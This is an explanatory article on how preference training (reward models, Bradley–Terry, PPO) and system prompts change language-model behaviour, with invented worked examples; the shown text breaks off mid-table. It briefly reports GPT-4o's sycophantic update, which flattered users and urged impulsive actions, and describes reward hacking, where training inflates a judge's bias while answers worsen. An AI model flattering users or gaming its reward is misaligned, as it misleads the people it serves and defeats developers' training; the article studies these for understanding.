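# Training on preferences and instructing by prompt: how each changes a language model's behaviour

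## Changing the weights and changing the prompt

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have adapted to answer requests. A developer can change how such a model answers by training it further, which changes its weights, the numbers inside it. This training often uses judgements that one answer is better than another. The developer can also leave the weights alone and add an instruction to the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers.

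Developers often use both training and prompting on the same model. Anthropic places a long set of instructions before every conversation in its Claude app, and the version for Claude Fable 5.1 has a new line about avoiding the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls the line a "hot fix". On this reading, Anthropic either found the overuse of "honestly" hard to train out or noticed it too late, so it added an instruction to the prompt instead.

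### The probability of an answer

The pieces of text, called tokens, are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. To produce an answer, the program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) defines a language model this way. If a model answering a question about a distance gives "12" a probability of 0.5, and then gives "km" a probability of 0.2, the answer "12 km" has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

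Two inputs fix these probabilities. The first is the weights, or parameters, written θ: the numbers inside the model, 774 million of them in the GPT-2 version that Ziegler and colleagues used. Training changes them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The second is the prompt, or context, written c: all the text the model has before it answers. The user's request x is strictly part of the prompt, but it helps to write it separately, because most comparisons hold the request constant and vary the text around it. With y for the answer, $y_t$ for its t-th token and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that one,

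$$\pi_\theta(y \mid c, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}).$$

The letter π stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning (training by reward) for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the actions are tokens.

Only θ, c and x determine how likely each answer is. Earlier turns of the chat, stored notes about the user and a web page the model has just looked up can influence the answer only as text in c. Two runs with the same θ, c and x can give different answers because the program draws at random, but both draw from the same distribution. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and Ziegler and colleagues counted it as part of the model. So for a given request, changing what a model tends to do means changing θ or c.

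### Where the weights come from

The weights begin as random numbers. In pretraining, a developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token that comes next in the text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text and treats a question as one more text to continue. Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026), a textbook on preference training, shows Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, completing the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base model, gave two sentences with Bush's name and dates in office.

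Requests for work go wrong in a similar way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's base model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more writing assignments about other characters. This is a reasonable continuation, since a web page with one writing exercise may well have several, but it is useless as a reply. Ouyang and colleagues attribute such failures to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

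Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. People or other models write example answers, and the developer trains the model further to make those answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage and hired some 40 contractors to write demonstrations and judge answers. SFT gets a model to reply instead of rambling, but it teaches quality only crudely. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) observed that the SFT objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. It also trains the model to imitate the bad examples in the data along with the good ones.

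In training on preferences, a person or another model judges which of several answers is better, instead of supplying an example answer. The developer trains a reward model on these judgements to score answers, then uses a reinforcement-learning method such as PPO to adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. When people make the judgements, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same sequence for ChatGPT, in which a base model goes through SFT and then reinforcement learning on a mixture of reward signals, whose relative weighting shapes the resulting behaviour.

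### What goes into the prompt

The system prompt is the text that the developer or operator places before the user's message. Users of a finished product rarely see it. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) reproduces a current one of several thousand words, dated 9 November 2026. Some of it supplies facts that the weights cannot contain. For example, Anthropic withdrew two models for some weeks in June 2026 to comply with US export controls. This happened after the training data for Claude Opus 5 ended, so the prompt includes an account of it, with the remark that Claude knows of it "only from this notice". Other passages prescribe a warm tone, allow at most one question per response, and ban the word "honestly", as Breunig noticed in Fable 5.1's prompt too.

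Training can also make part of a prompt unnecessary. An earlier Claude prompt had to state who the US president was, because the model's older knowledge led it to deny that Donald Trump held the office. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that this passage was gone from the prompt for version 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026. The model had by then learned the fact from its training data.

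### An invented example

Take a model that, asked about distances and weights, uses metric units in 20% of its answers. All the figures here are made up. Call its weights $\theta_0$, and write ∅ for a prompt with no instruction about units. Adding the sentence "Use metric units" (call it m) raises the share to 95%. Alternatively, the developer leaves the prompt alone and trains on judgements that favour metric answers, which produces new weights $\theta_1$ and a share of 90%:

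$$P_{\theta_0}(\text{metric} \mid \varnothing) = 0.20, \qquad P_{\theta_0}(\text{metric} \mid m) = 0.95, \qquad P_{\theta_1}(\text{metric} \mid \varnothing) = 0.90.$$

Each share is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y \mid c, x)$ over all answers y that use metric units, averaged over the requests.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far each intervention has moved the model. For two distributions p and q over answers,

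$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when p and q are equal and grows as p puts weight on answers that q makes rare. Counting only whether an answer is metric, and using natural logarithms, the divergence produced by the instruction is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.20) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.80) ≈ 1.34. Training produces a divergence of about 1.15. The order of the two distributions matters, and exchanging p and q changes the first figure to 1.91. These figures are lower bounds, since the wording of the answers may have shifted in ways that a count of units misses. Preference training normally penalises KL divergence from the starting model to keep the policy from drifting too far.

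By this measure the two interventions look much alike, but they differ once the instruction is deleted. The first model falls back to 20%, because $\theta_0$ never changed. The second stays at 90% in every conversation, including one with an American cook who wanted ounces but did not think to ask for them. Asking for ounces in the prompt may well override the trained habit, though how reliably it does so has to be tested.

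### Persistence, scope, cost, reversal

An instruction affects a model only while it is in the prompt, and even then its effect can weaken. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 mentions a reminder that the company may add to a user's message to keep Claude following its instructions in a long conversation. Trained behaviour needs no such reminder, because the changed weights are used to compute every token.

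A prompt affects only the products that use it, whereas new weights affect everyone who uses that version of the model. A developer who writes "Use metric units" into one product leaves every other product unchanged. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the Claude app's system prompt do not apply to the programming interface (API) that other firms use to build on Claude. Training on some subjects can also change behaviour on others, for better and worse. Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to follow instructions using data that was over 96% English, and the ability partly carried over to other languages and to questions about computer code. But the training also unintentionally made their first version worse at several standard reading and translation tests.

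Instructions have side effects too. Claude's older prompt discouraged bullet points without giving a reason, and Breunig partly blames that prompt for a style that crams curt points into dense paragraphs.

Training is a large expense at the start. Ouyang and colleagues put SFT of their largest model at 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second) and the reinforcement-learning stage at 60, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Together the two stages took under 2% as much compute as pretraining, and the contractors' pay was an additional cost. The share has since grown to about 5% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, according to the *RLHF Book*, which predicts that it will keep rising. An instruction costs almost nothing to write, but the developer pays for it on each call. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*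 (2026) list Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens. At that price, before any discount, a ten-token sentence about metric units adds $80 to a million calls, and a 5,000-token system prompt adds $40,000.

In April 2025, OpenAI used both a prompt change and a return to earlier weights to undo the effects of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI thinks a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. Late on the Sunday after the release, staff changed the system prompt, which quickly mitigated much of the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours. Developers can reverse a change to the weights if they have kept a copy of the old ones, but restoring that copy undoes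 every change made since. The full rollback therefore also removed the update's work on memory and fresher data.

The two routes are less separate than this comparison suggests, because the weights determine what an instruction does. Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, their name for the trained models, on prompts likely to draw out offensive text. With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without the instruction it had no advantage, and when asked for toxic text, its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. At least on this test, training seems to have changed how the model responds to instructions more than how it behaves without them. Something similar may explain a recent cut to Claude's prompt, which replaced a detailed schedule of how many searches to run with one sentence about using as many as needed.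 Breunig suspects that the newer weights may have made Claude follow the old numbers too literally. This is a guess from outside the company, but it fits reports that instructions written for older models work badly with newer ones.

### From backflips to assistants

Preference training began outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) sought to teach behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and asked which was better. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models. With 5,000 comparisons, they could make GPT-2 continue stories in a chosen style. With 60,000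 comparisons on summarisation, they produced "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source, perhaps because the judges used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues worked more closely with their judges and got real summaries. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger with only supervised training. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to general requests, and people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is now one stage of training among several. Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and OpenAI credits the better alignment of its GPT-6 Astra to changes ranging from the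 pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning.

The system prompt has remained in use throughout, and Anthropic's has grown long enough to read as a description of how the company wants Claude to behave. A developer can usually write such a description in plain words. How much of that behaviour can the prompt produce, and how much has to come from the weights?

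## From preference judgements to a reward model

To train a language model by reinforcement learning, a developer needs a score for every answer the model produces during the run. People could score the answers one by one, but training would have to pause while they did. Developers usually collect people's judgements beforehand instead and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model can then score as many new answers as the run requires.

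### Rankings and pairs

Take the request "How far is Lyon from Paris?" Four runs of the same model might give these answers:

- A: "About 465 km by road."
- B: "About 289 miles by road."
- C: "Lyon is quite far from Paris."
- D: "About 46 km."

A labeller who likes metric units might rank the four answers in the order A, B, C, D. The developer splits this ranking into six pairs (A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, C over D) and records the winner and loser of each. A ranking of K answers gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36.

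The preferred answer in a pair is not necessarily good. C beats D only because a useless reply does less harm than a false one. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the *RLHF Book*) that models can learn from well-labelled comparisons even when every answer to a prompt is wrong.

Developers could ask labellers to score each answer instead, but people use scales differently. One labeller's 7 may be another's 5, and the same labeller may grow stricter over a long day. In a comparison, one person applies one standard to both answers. Scores are also coarse. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, scored sets of four answers from 1 to 10, and about a fifth of the cases ended in a tie. Some datasets still use scores. Developers turn UltraFeedback's scores into pairs, for example, by matching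 the highest-scoring answer with a random lower-scoring one.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A reward model takes a request x and an answer y and returns a single number, $r_\phi(x, y)$, where φ is the model's weights. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, with a layer that has one output. The new layer computes the score from the model's internal state at the last token of the answer.

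A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links the scores to the judgements. Writing $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of two answers to the same request,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives the second form. Equal scores predict an even chance, and the larger the gap, the more certain the prediction. Training adjusts φ to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

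$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the winner of a pair and $y_l$ the loser.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.8. The gap is 1.2, so the predicted probability that the labeller chooses A is σ(1.2) ≈ 0.77. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −ln 0.77 ≈ 0.26. If the labeller chose B, which had a predicted probability of 0.23, the loss is about 1.46.

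The surprising judgement also produces the larger correction. Differentiating the loss with respect to the gap shows that a win for A widens the gap with a strength of 0.23, while a win for B narrows it with a strength of 0.77. If 77 of every 100 labellers choose A, these effects cancel, because 77 × 0.23 = 23 × 0.77. The gap therefore settles where the predicted probability matches the share of labellers who choose A. If they all choose A, no judgement narrows the gap, and it keeps growing until training stops.

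Only the difference between two answers' scores affects the loss. Adding 100 to scores of 2.0 and 0.8 gives 102.0 and 100.8, and the prediction is still 77%. The added constant can vary from one request to the next, because both answers in a pair belong to the same request. Adding 5 to the score of every answer about Lyon and subtracting 3 from the score of every answer about baking bread would leave all the predictions unchanged. So a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, and the judgements alone do not establish whether a reply about Lyon is better than a reply about bread. Gaps are also hard to compare between reward models, because their scales can differ with their training. For this reason, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, compared models by how often they preferred the right answer and ignored the size of the gap.

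### InstructGPT's labellers

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on 33,207 training prompts. Customers of OpenAI's API had written 26,584 of them, and labellers wrote the rest. For each prompt, a labeller saw four to nine answers, rated each from 1 to 7, and then ranked them. The team trained the reward model on the rankings, leaving out tied pairs.

Pairs from one prompt overlap heavily, since each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training pairs too closely and predicting new ones poorly. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and dividing the loss by the number of pairs. The model then scored each answer only once, and a prompt with 36 pairs counted no more than a prompt with six. Finally, they shifted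 the scores so that answers written by the labellers averaged zero.

The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy it trained had 175 billion. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and it would have greatly increased the compute needed for the reinforcement-learning stage.

Labellers agreed with each other on which answer was better 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, the researchers divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the judgements of four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. The small drop suggests the models had learned preferences the labellers shared, although all five groups came from the same carefully screened team.

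A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which two labellers agree, because the model can predict the majority's choice, which is easier to match than one labeller's. If every pair divided the labellers 84 to 16, two of them would agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), but a perfect reward model would be right 84% of the time. If they were instead unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, both figures would be about 73%. InstructGPT's reward model, with 72.4% accuracy, may therefore have learned nearly all there was to learn, or it may have missed a good deal. Repeated judgements of the same pairs would help to distinguish these cases, but OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons to save money.

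The labellers worked from written guidelines, which could influence InstructGPT only through the rankings. While collecting training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. OpenAI also asked labellers to reward epistemic humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why the trained model hedged even when a simple question had a clear answer.

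### AI judges and written principles

Developers can replace the labeller with a language model and the guidelines with a prompt. The *RLHF Book* reproduces an influential 2023 prompt that instructs a model to act as an impartial judge of two answers, explain its comparison, and then choose A, B or a tie. The prompt lists qualities to consider, such as accuracy and depth, and includes an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers.

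Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, made such judgements part of training. The "constitution" was a short list of principles in plain English. First, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers using these principles, and Anthropic fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. In the next stage, AI feedback, Anthropic gave a model a request, two answers labelled A and B, and one principle drawn at random, and asked which answer fitted the principle better. Anthropic used the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" as the label, so a pair could count as 80% for A rather than simply as a win for A. It then trained a reward model on these harmlessness labels and on human judgements of helpfulness, and used that reward model for reinforcement learning.

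In this second stage the principle is in the judge's prompt and absent from the prompt of the model in training. If J is the judge's score, p the principle and y an answer drawn from the policy, then

$$y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x), \qquad r = J(x, y, p).$$

The policy's weights change only in response to the reward r. Two principles with different wording have the same effect on training if they lead the judge to the same scores, and an explanation of why a principle matters makes no difference unless it changes a score. The text therefore has far fewer ways to influence the policy than it would in the policy's own prompt, where every word can affect the answer directly.

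A more recent variant replaces general principles with a rubric, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines as a list of criteria specific to each prompt. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a version in which the judge receives the request, the answer and one criterion, and replies "True" or "False". The answer earns the criterion's weight in points if the reply is "True" and nothing otherwise. Developers commonly add up the points across criteria to get the reward.

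*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied rubrics to medicine and science, where good answers can often take more than one form. Language models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 rubric items for each prompt, and labelled each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. This type of training can be cheap. A small run in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with about seven yes-or-no criteria each, and the judging cost about $12. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell.

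Adding up points loses information, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. Suppose a rubric for the Lyon question gives three points for the right distance, two for using kilometres and one for brevity. A rambling but correct answer in miles then earns three points, the same as a short, wrong answer in kilometres. Yazdani and colleagues gave more weight to criteria that better distinguished between the policy's current answers, and their method scored 1.7 points higher than a standard one across four sets of tasks. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) also found problems in the criteria themselves: machine-written rubrics often leave gaps, count the same quality twice or reward the wrong thing. The paper's method breaks broad criteria into narrower ones and removes those that are redundant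 or favour worse answers.

### Accuracy on RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test of reward models and AI judges, built from 1,865 prompts. Five of its six domains cover factuality, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". In these, the model must give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so guessing earns 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, and its scores for right answers such as red and green differ less from each other than from the score of any wrong answer.

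The best model in 2025 was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a dedicated reward model with only 8 billion parameters, which scored 84.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% as a judge, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. Precise instructions were the weak point for all three. Skywork's model got 66.3% of them right, and Claude Opus 4 only 41.9%. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026) still found a large gap between an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, at 87.6%, and the general-purpose Qwen3-32B, at 73.2%.

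Prompted judges can close much of this gap without changes to their weights. Lail and Markham added one sentence to GPT-5.4's prompt, telling it what to focus on in each domain, and also tried averaging eight scores per answer. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, developed longer guidance for each domain. They had a model study 100 example cases and propose several judging procedures, kept the ones that worked best, and added detailed principles. Both teams left out Ties, so the last column of the table gives Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's score on the other five domains, calculated from Malik and colleagues' results. This score differs between the two teams because Lail and Markham count every prompt equally, whereas Yue and colleagues count every domain equally.

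| Judge | Prompt and scoring | Score | Skywork, same averaging | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | standard | 71.7% | 89% | Lail and Markham |
| GPT-5.4 | one added sentence | 74.7% | 89% | Lail and Markham |
| GPT-5.4 | added sentence, mean of eight scores | 83.6% | 89% | Lail and Markham |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | standard | 68.3% | 85% | Yue and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | rubric it wrote for each request | 68.7% | 85% | Yue and colleagues |
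| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | guidance developed on 100 cases per domain | 86.8% | 85% | Yue and colleagues |

The 18.5-point gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is large, but the 100 cases came from the benchmark itself, so part of the gain may come from guidance that describes the benchmark's conventions, such as which requests to refuse. More text does not always help. Qwen3-8B fell from 57.0% to 50.6% when it judged by rubrics it had written itself. Yue and colleagues traced many such failures to missing or overly rigid criteria, which arise because the model writes the rubric before seeing the answers. Training and guidance can also work together, since the same method raised a judge already trained for the task from about 62% to 75%.

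A reward model with a higher benchmark score does not always produce a better policy. Malik and colleagues first tested 113 reward models by best-of-N sampling, in which a fixed language model writes several answers (here 16) and the reward model picks one. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with the results (0.87). They then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Suitable reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8% to 68.5% gave similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring ones did worse, because the researchers had built them on a different fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 than the policy, or had trained them on different kinds of prompts.

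### Strength of preference

A labeller may prefer one answer to another slightly or strongly. Some early projects recorded the strength of the preference on an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert they still reduced each judgement to a winner and a loser before training.

The score gap cannot make up for this loss, because the gap depends on how predictably labellers choose the winner. If every labeller slightly prefers kilometres, answer A scores far higher than answer B. If 77% of labellers think kilometres essential and the others slightly prefer miles, the gap settles at 1.2. The trivial improvement then earns a larger reward than the one most people care about.

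Meta tried to restore the missing information in Llama 2 by subtracting a margin m from the score gap inside the loss, with a larger m for stronger preferences. In an example from the *RLHF Book*, the winner is rated 5 and the loser 2, so m = 3. At a score gap of 1.2, the margin raises the loss from 0.26 to 1.95, so training pushes the scores further apart. Meta dropped the margin from Llama 3 because the improvements from it diminished at larger scale.

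### Disagreement between people

If half the labellers insist on kilometres and the other half on miles, the best-fitting scores for A and B are equal, just as they would be if nobody cared. One person's preferences can also be hard to model. The *RLHF Book*'s *Lecture 8* notes that preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and are sometimes circular. Someone might prefer one answer to a second for its brevity, the second to a third for its accuracy, and the third to the first for its tone. No three scores can reproduce this pattern, and the Bradley–Terry model's best fit gives all three answers the same score.

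The choice of labellers therefore matters. Among the 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered a survey, the largest national groups were Filipino (22%), Bangladeshi (22%) and American (17%), and three-quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to members of a minority when a text particularly affects that minority. They also propose models that people could prompt to represent different groups, so that the prompt, rather than training alone, would determine whose preferences the model follows. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 papers in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* and concluded that it was still unclear how to collect feedback on highly subjective preferences without bias.

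AI judges disagree as well. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with rubrics under five different judges, and the choice of judge alone caused a substantial spread in results. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than the best single judge. Giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed did help. This makes the reward less noisy, but the policy is not trained on the contested answers, which may be the ones where a developer most needs to decide what the model should do.

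### Length, agreement and other biases

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge's score as a sum of three terms:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon.$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, B is a consistent bias towards features such as length, flattery or assurances of correctness, and ε is random noise. Over-optimisation occurs when training raises B instead of real quality, so the score rises while the answers get worse.

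Averaging eight scores from GPT-5.4 raised its accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% without any added instructions, because much of the noise cancelled out. But a judge that favours long answers will do so in all eight scores, so averaging does not reduce B in the formula. To reduce B, a developer has to change the judge's instructions, its training data or the judge itself.

Lambert considers a bias towards length or heavy formatting easier to detect and correct than one towards agreement. Length is easy to measure, but labellers often like flattery, and the developer may not think to mention it in the guidelines. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal for GPT-4o was probably biased towards agreement.

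Benchmarks only partly protect against length bias. *CLM-as-a-Judge* found that a rule based on length alone scored 22.3% on RewardBench 2, slightly below chance, so a model can't do well on it by favouring length alone. But the benchmark mostly compares a correct answer with flawed ones, so it could miss a mild bias towards length. That bias could still decide between two good answers, a choice that becomes more common as the policy improves.

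Ghazaryan and Dönmez found a similar blind spot for social bias. Across 24 reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated with accuracy on questions about safety and morality (0.80) and with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56). The correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes was −0.37, so higher-scoring models tended to favour them slightly more. The wording of the request also strongly affected some results. In one test of everyday moral judgement, the same 70-billion-parameter reward model preferred the acceptable action in 39% of pairs when every request contained an identical general question, and in 99.6% when the request spelled out the task.

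## From reward scores to changed weights: PPO and its relatives

A reward model returns one number for a finished answer. Training has to turn that number into a small change to each of the policy's weights, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Neural networks normally learn by following a gradient. A program calculates how some quantity would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that improves it. This works for training the reward model, because its loss changes smoothly with its weights, but the score of a generated answer does not change smoothly with the policy's weights.

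### Why the score has no usable gradient

Suppose a policy answering the question about Lyon is about to name a unit. It gives "km" a probability of 0.20 and "miles" 0.80. The program draws "miles", and the reward model scores the answer 0.8. If a small change to the weights raises the probability of "km" to 0.2001, the same random draw will almost certainly still produce "miles", and the score will still be exactly 0.8. Very rarely, the change will switch the draw to "km" and the score will jump to 2.0. The score of a drawn answer is therefore flat nearly everywhere, with occasional jumps, so its slope doesn't show which way to move the weights.

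The average score over many draws does change smoothly. In this example the nudge raises it by 0.0001 × 1.2 = 0.00012. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, try to increase this average:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y).$$

No computer can work through the whole sum. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about $10^{47}$ possible answers of ten tokens. But a short calculation, which Lambert sets out in full, turns the gradient into something a program can estimate from a few answers:

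$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big].$$

The score of a given text does not depend on θ, so only the probabilities need differentiating. The middle step uses the identity that the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π. The result is an average over answers sampled from the policy. The program can therefore sample some answers (called rollouts), score them, and adjust the weights to make each answer more likely, with a strength proportional to its score.

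This procedure does not differentiate the reward, so the reward can come from anything that outputs a number, such as a reward model, an AI judge with a rubric, or a program that checks a sum.

The probability of an answer is a product of token probabilities, so the gradient of its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning both use this gradient, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes them with one formula. SFT multiplies the gradient by 1 for every example in its dataset, so it can only make those examples more likely. Reinforcement learning usually trains on text the policy has just written and multiplies the gradient by a number that depends on the reward. If that number is negative, the answer becomes less likely.

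The reward enters the update only as this multiplier. The score is not in the prompt, and the policy does not need to receive it in any other form. This does not settle whether many such updates could still lead a model to pursue reward as a goal.

### Subtracting a baseline

If every score is positive, the formula pushes every drawn answer up, including the bad ones. Good answers still win in the long run, because they get larger pushes and the probabilities must add up to 1. Over a small number of draws, though, luck can swamp the difference. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b, roughly the score one would expect for that prompt. What remains is the advantage:

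$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ (r(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big].$$

The baseline leaves the average update unchanged because its contribution is $b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is b times the gradient of 1, or zero. This holds as long as b does not depend on the answer, though it may depend on the prompt. Bradley–Terry scores contain an arbitrary constant that can differ between prompts, and a prompt-specific baseline cancels it. Ronald Williams's REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992, already included a baseline.

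Take a toy model with two possible answers, one in kilometres and one in miles. It has two adjustable numbers, called logits, one for each answer. Both start at 0, and the probability of "km" is $e^{z_{km}} / (e^{z_{km}} + e^{z_{mi}})$, so each answer starts at 50%. The reward is 1 for kilometres and 0 for miles, and the baseline is 0.5. Suppose the program draws each answer once:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Gradient of log-probability (km logit, miles logit) | Advantage × gradient |
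|---|---|---|---|---|
| km | 1 | +0.5 | (+0.5, −0.5) | (+0.25, −0.25) |
| miles | 0 | −0.5 | (−0.5, +0.5) | (+0.25, −0.25) |

The average of the last column is (+0.25, −0.25). A step of size 1 therefore moves the logits to 0.25 and −0.25, and the probability of "km" becomes σ(0.5) ≈ 0.622.

Both rows give the same update, so with this baseline even a single draw moves the model in the right direction. Without a baseline, drawing "km" would give a push twice as large and drawing "miles" would give none. The update would still be correct on average, but noisier. Adding 100 to both rewards would make it much noisier. A draw of "miles" would then push its logit up by 50, and only a later draw of "km", with its push of 50.5, could correct this. Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 gives the updates in the table again.

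### One score for many tokens

An answer may have hundreds of tokens but only one score. The simplest approach gives every token the same advantage, but then a filler word gets as much credit as the number that made the answer correct. To divide the credit more finely, PPO uses a value model, a second language model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. If the prediction rises after a token, that token probably helped.

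Let $s_t$ be the prompt plus everything before the t-th token, $V(s_t)$ the prediction at that point, and $r_t$ any reward that arrives with the token. The surprise at each token is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

with the value after the last token set to zero. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the surprises from that token onwards and gives later ones less weight:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\, \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

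The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. In robotics, these formulas usually include a discount factor that makes distant rewards count for less. Language-model training normally omits it because the score applies to the whole answer and there is no reason to count early tokens for less.

For example, a model might answer "About 465 km", treated here as three tokens, and receive a final reward of 1. Before the answer begins, the value model predicts 0.5. "About" does not change this prediction, and "465" raises it to 0.7.

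| Token | Predicted reward before the token | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About | 0.5 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
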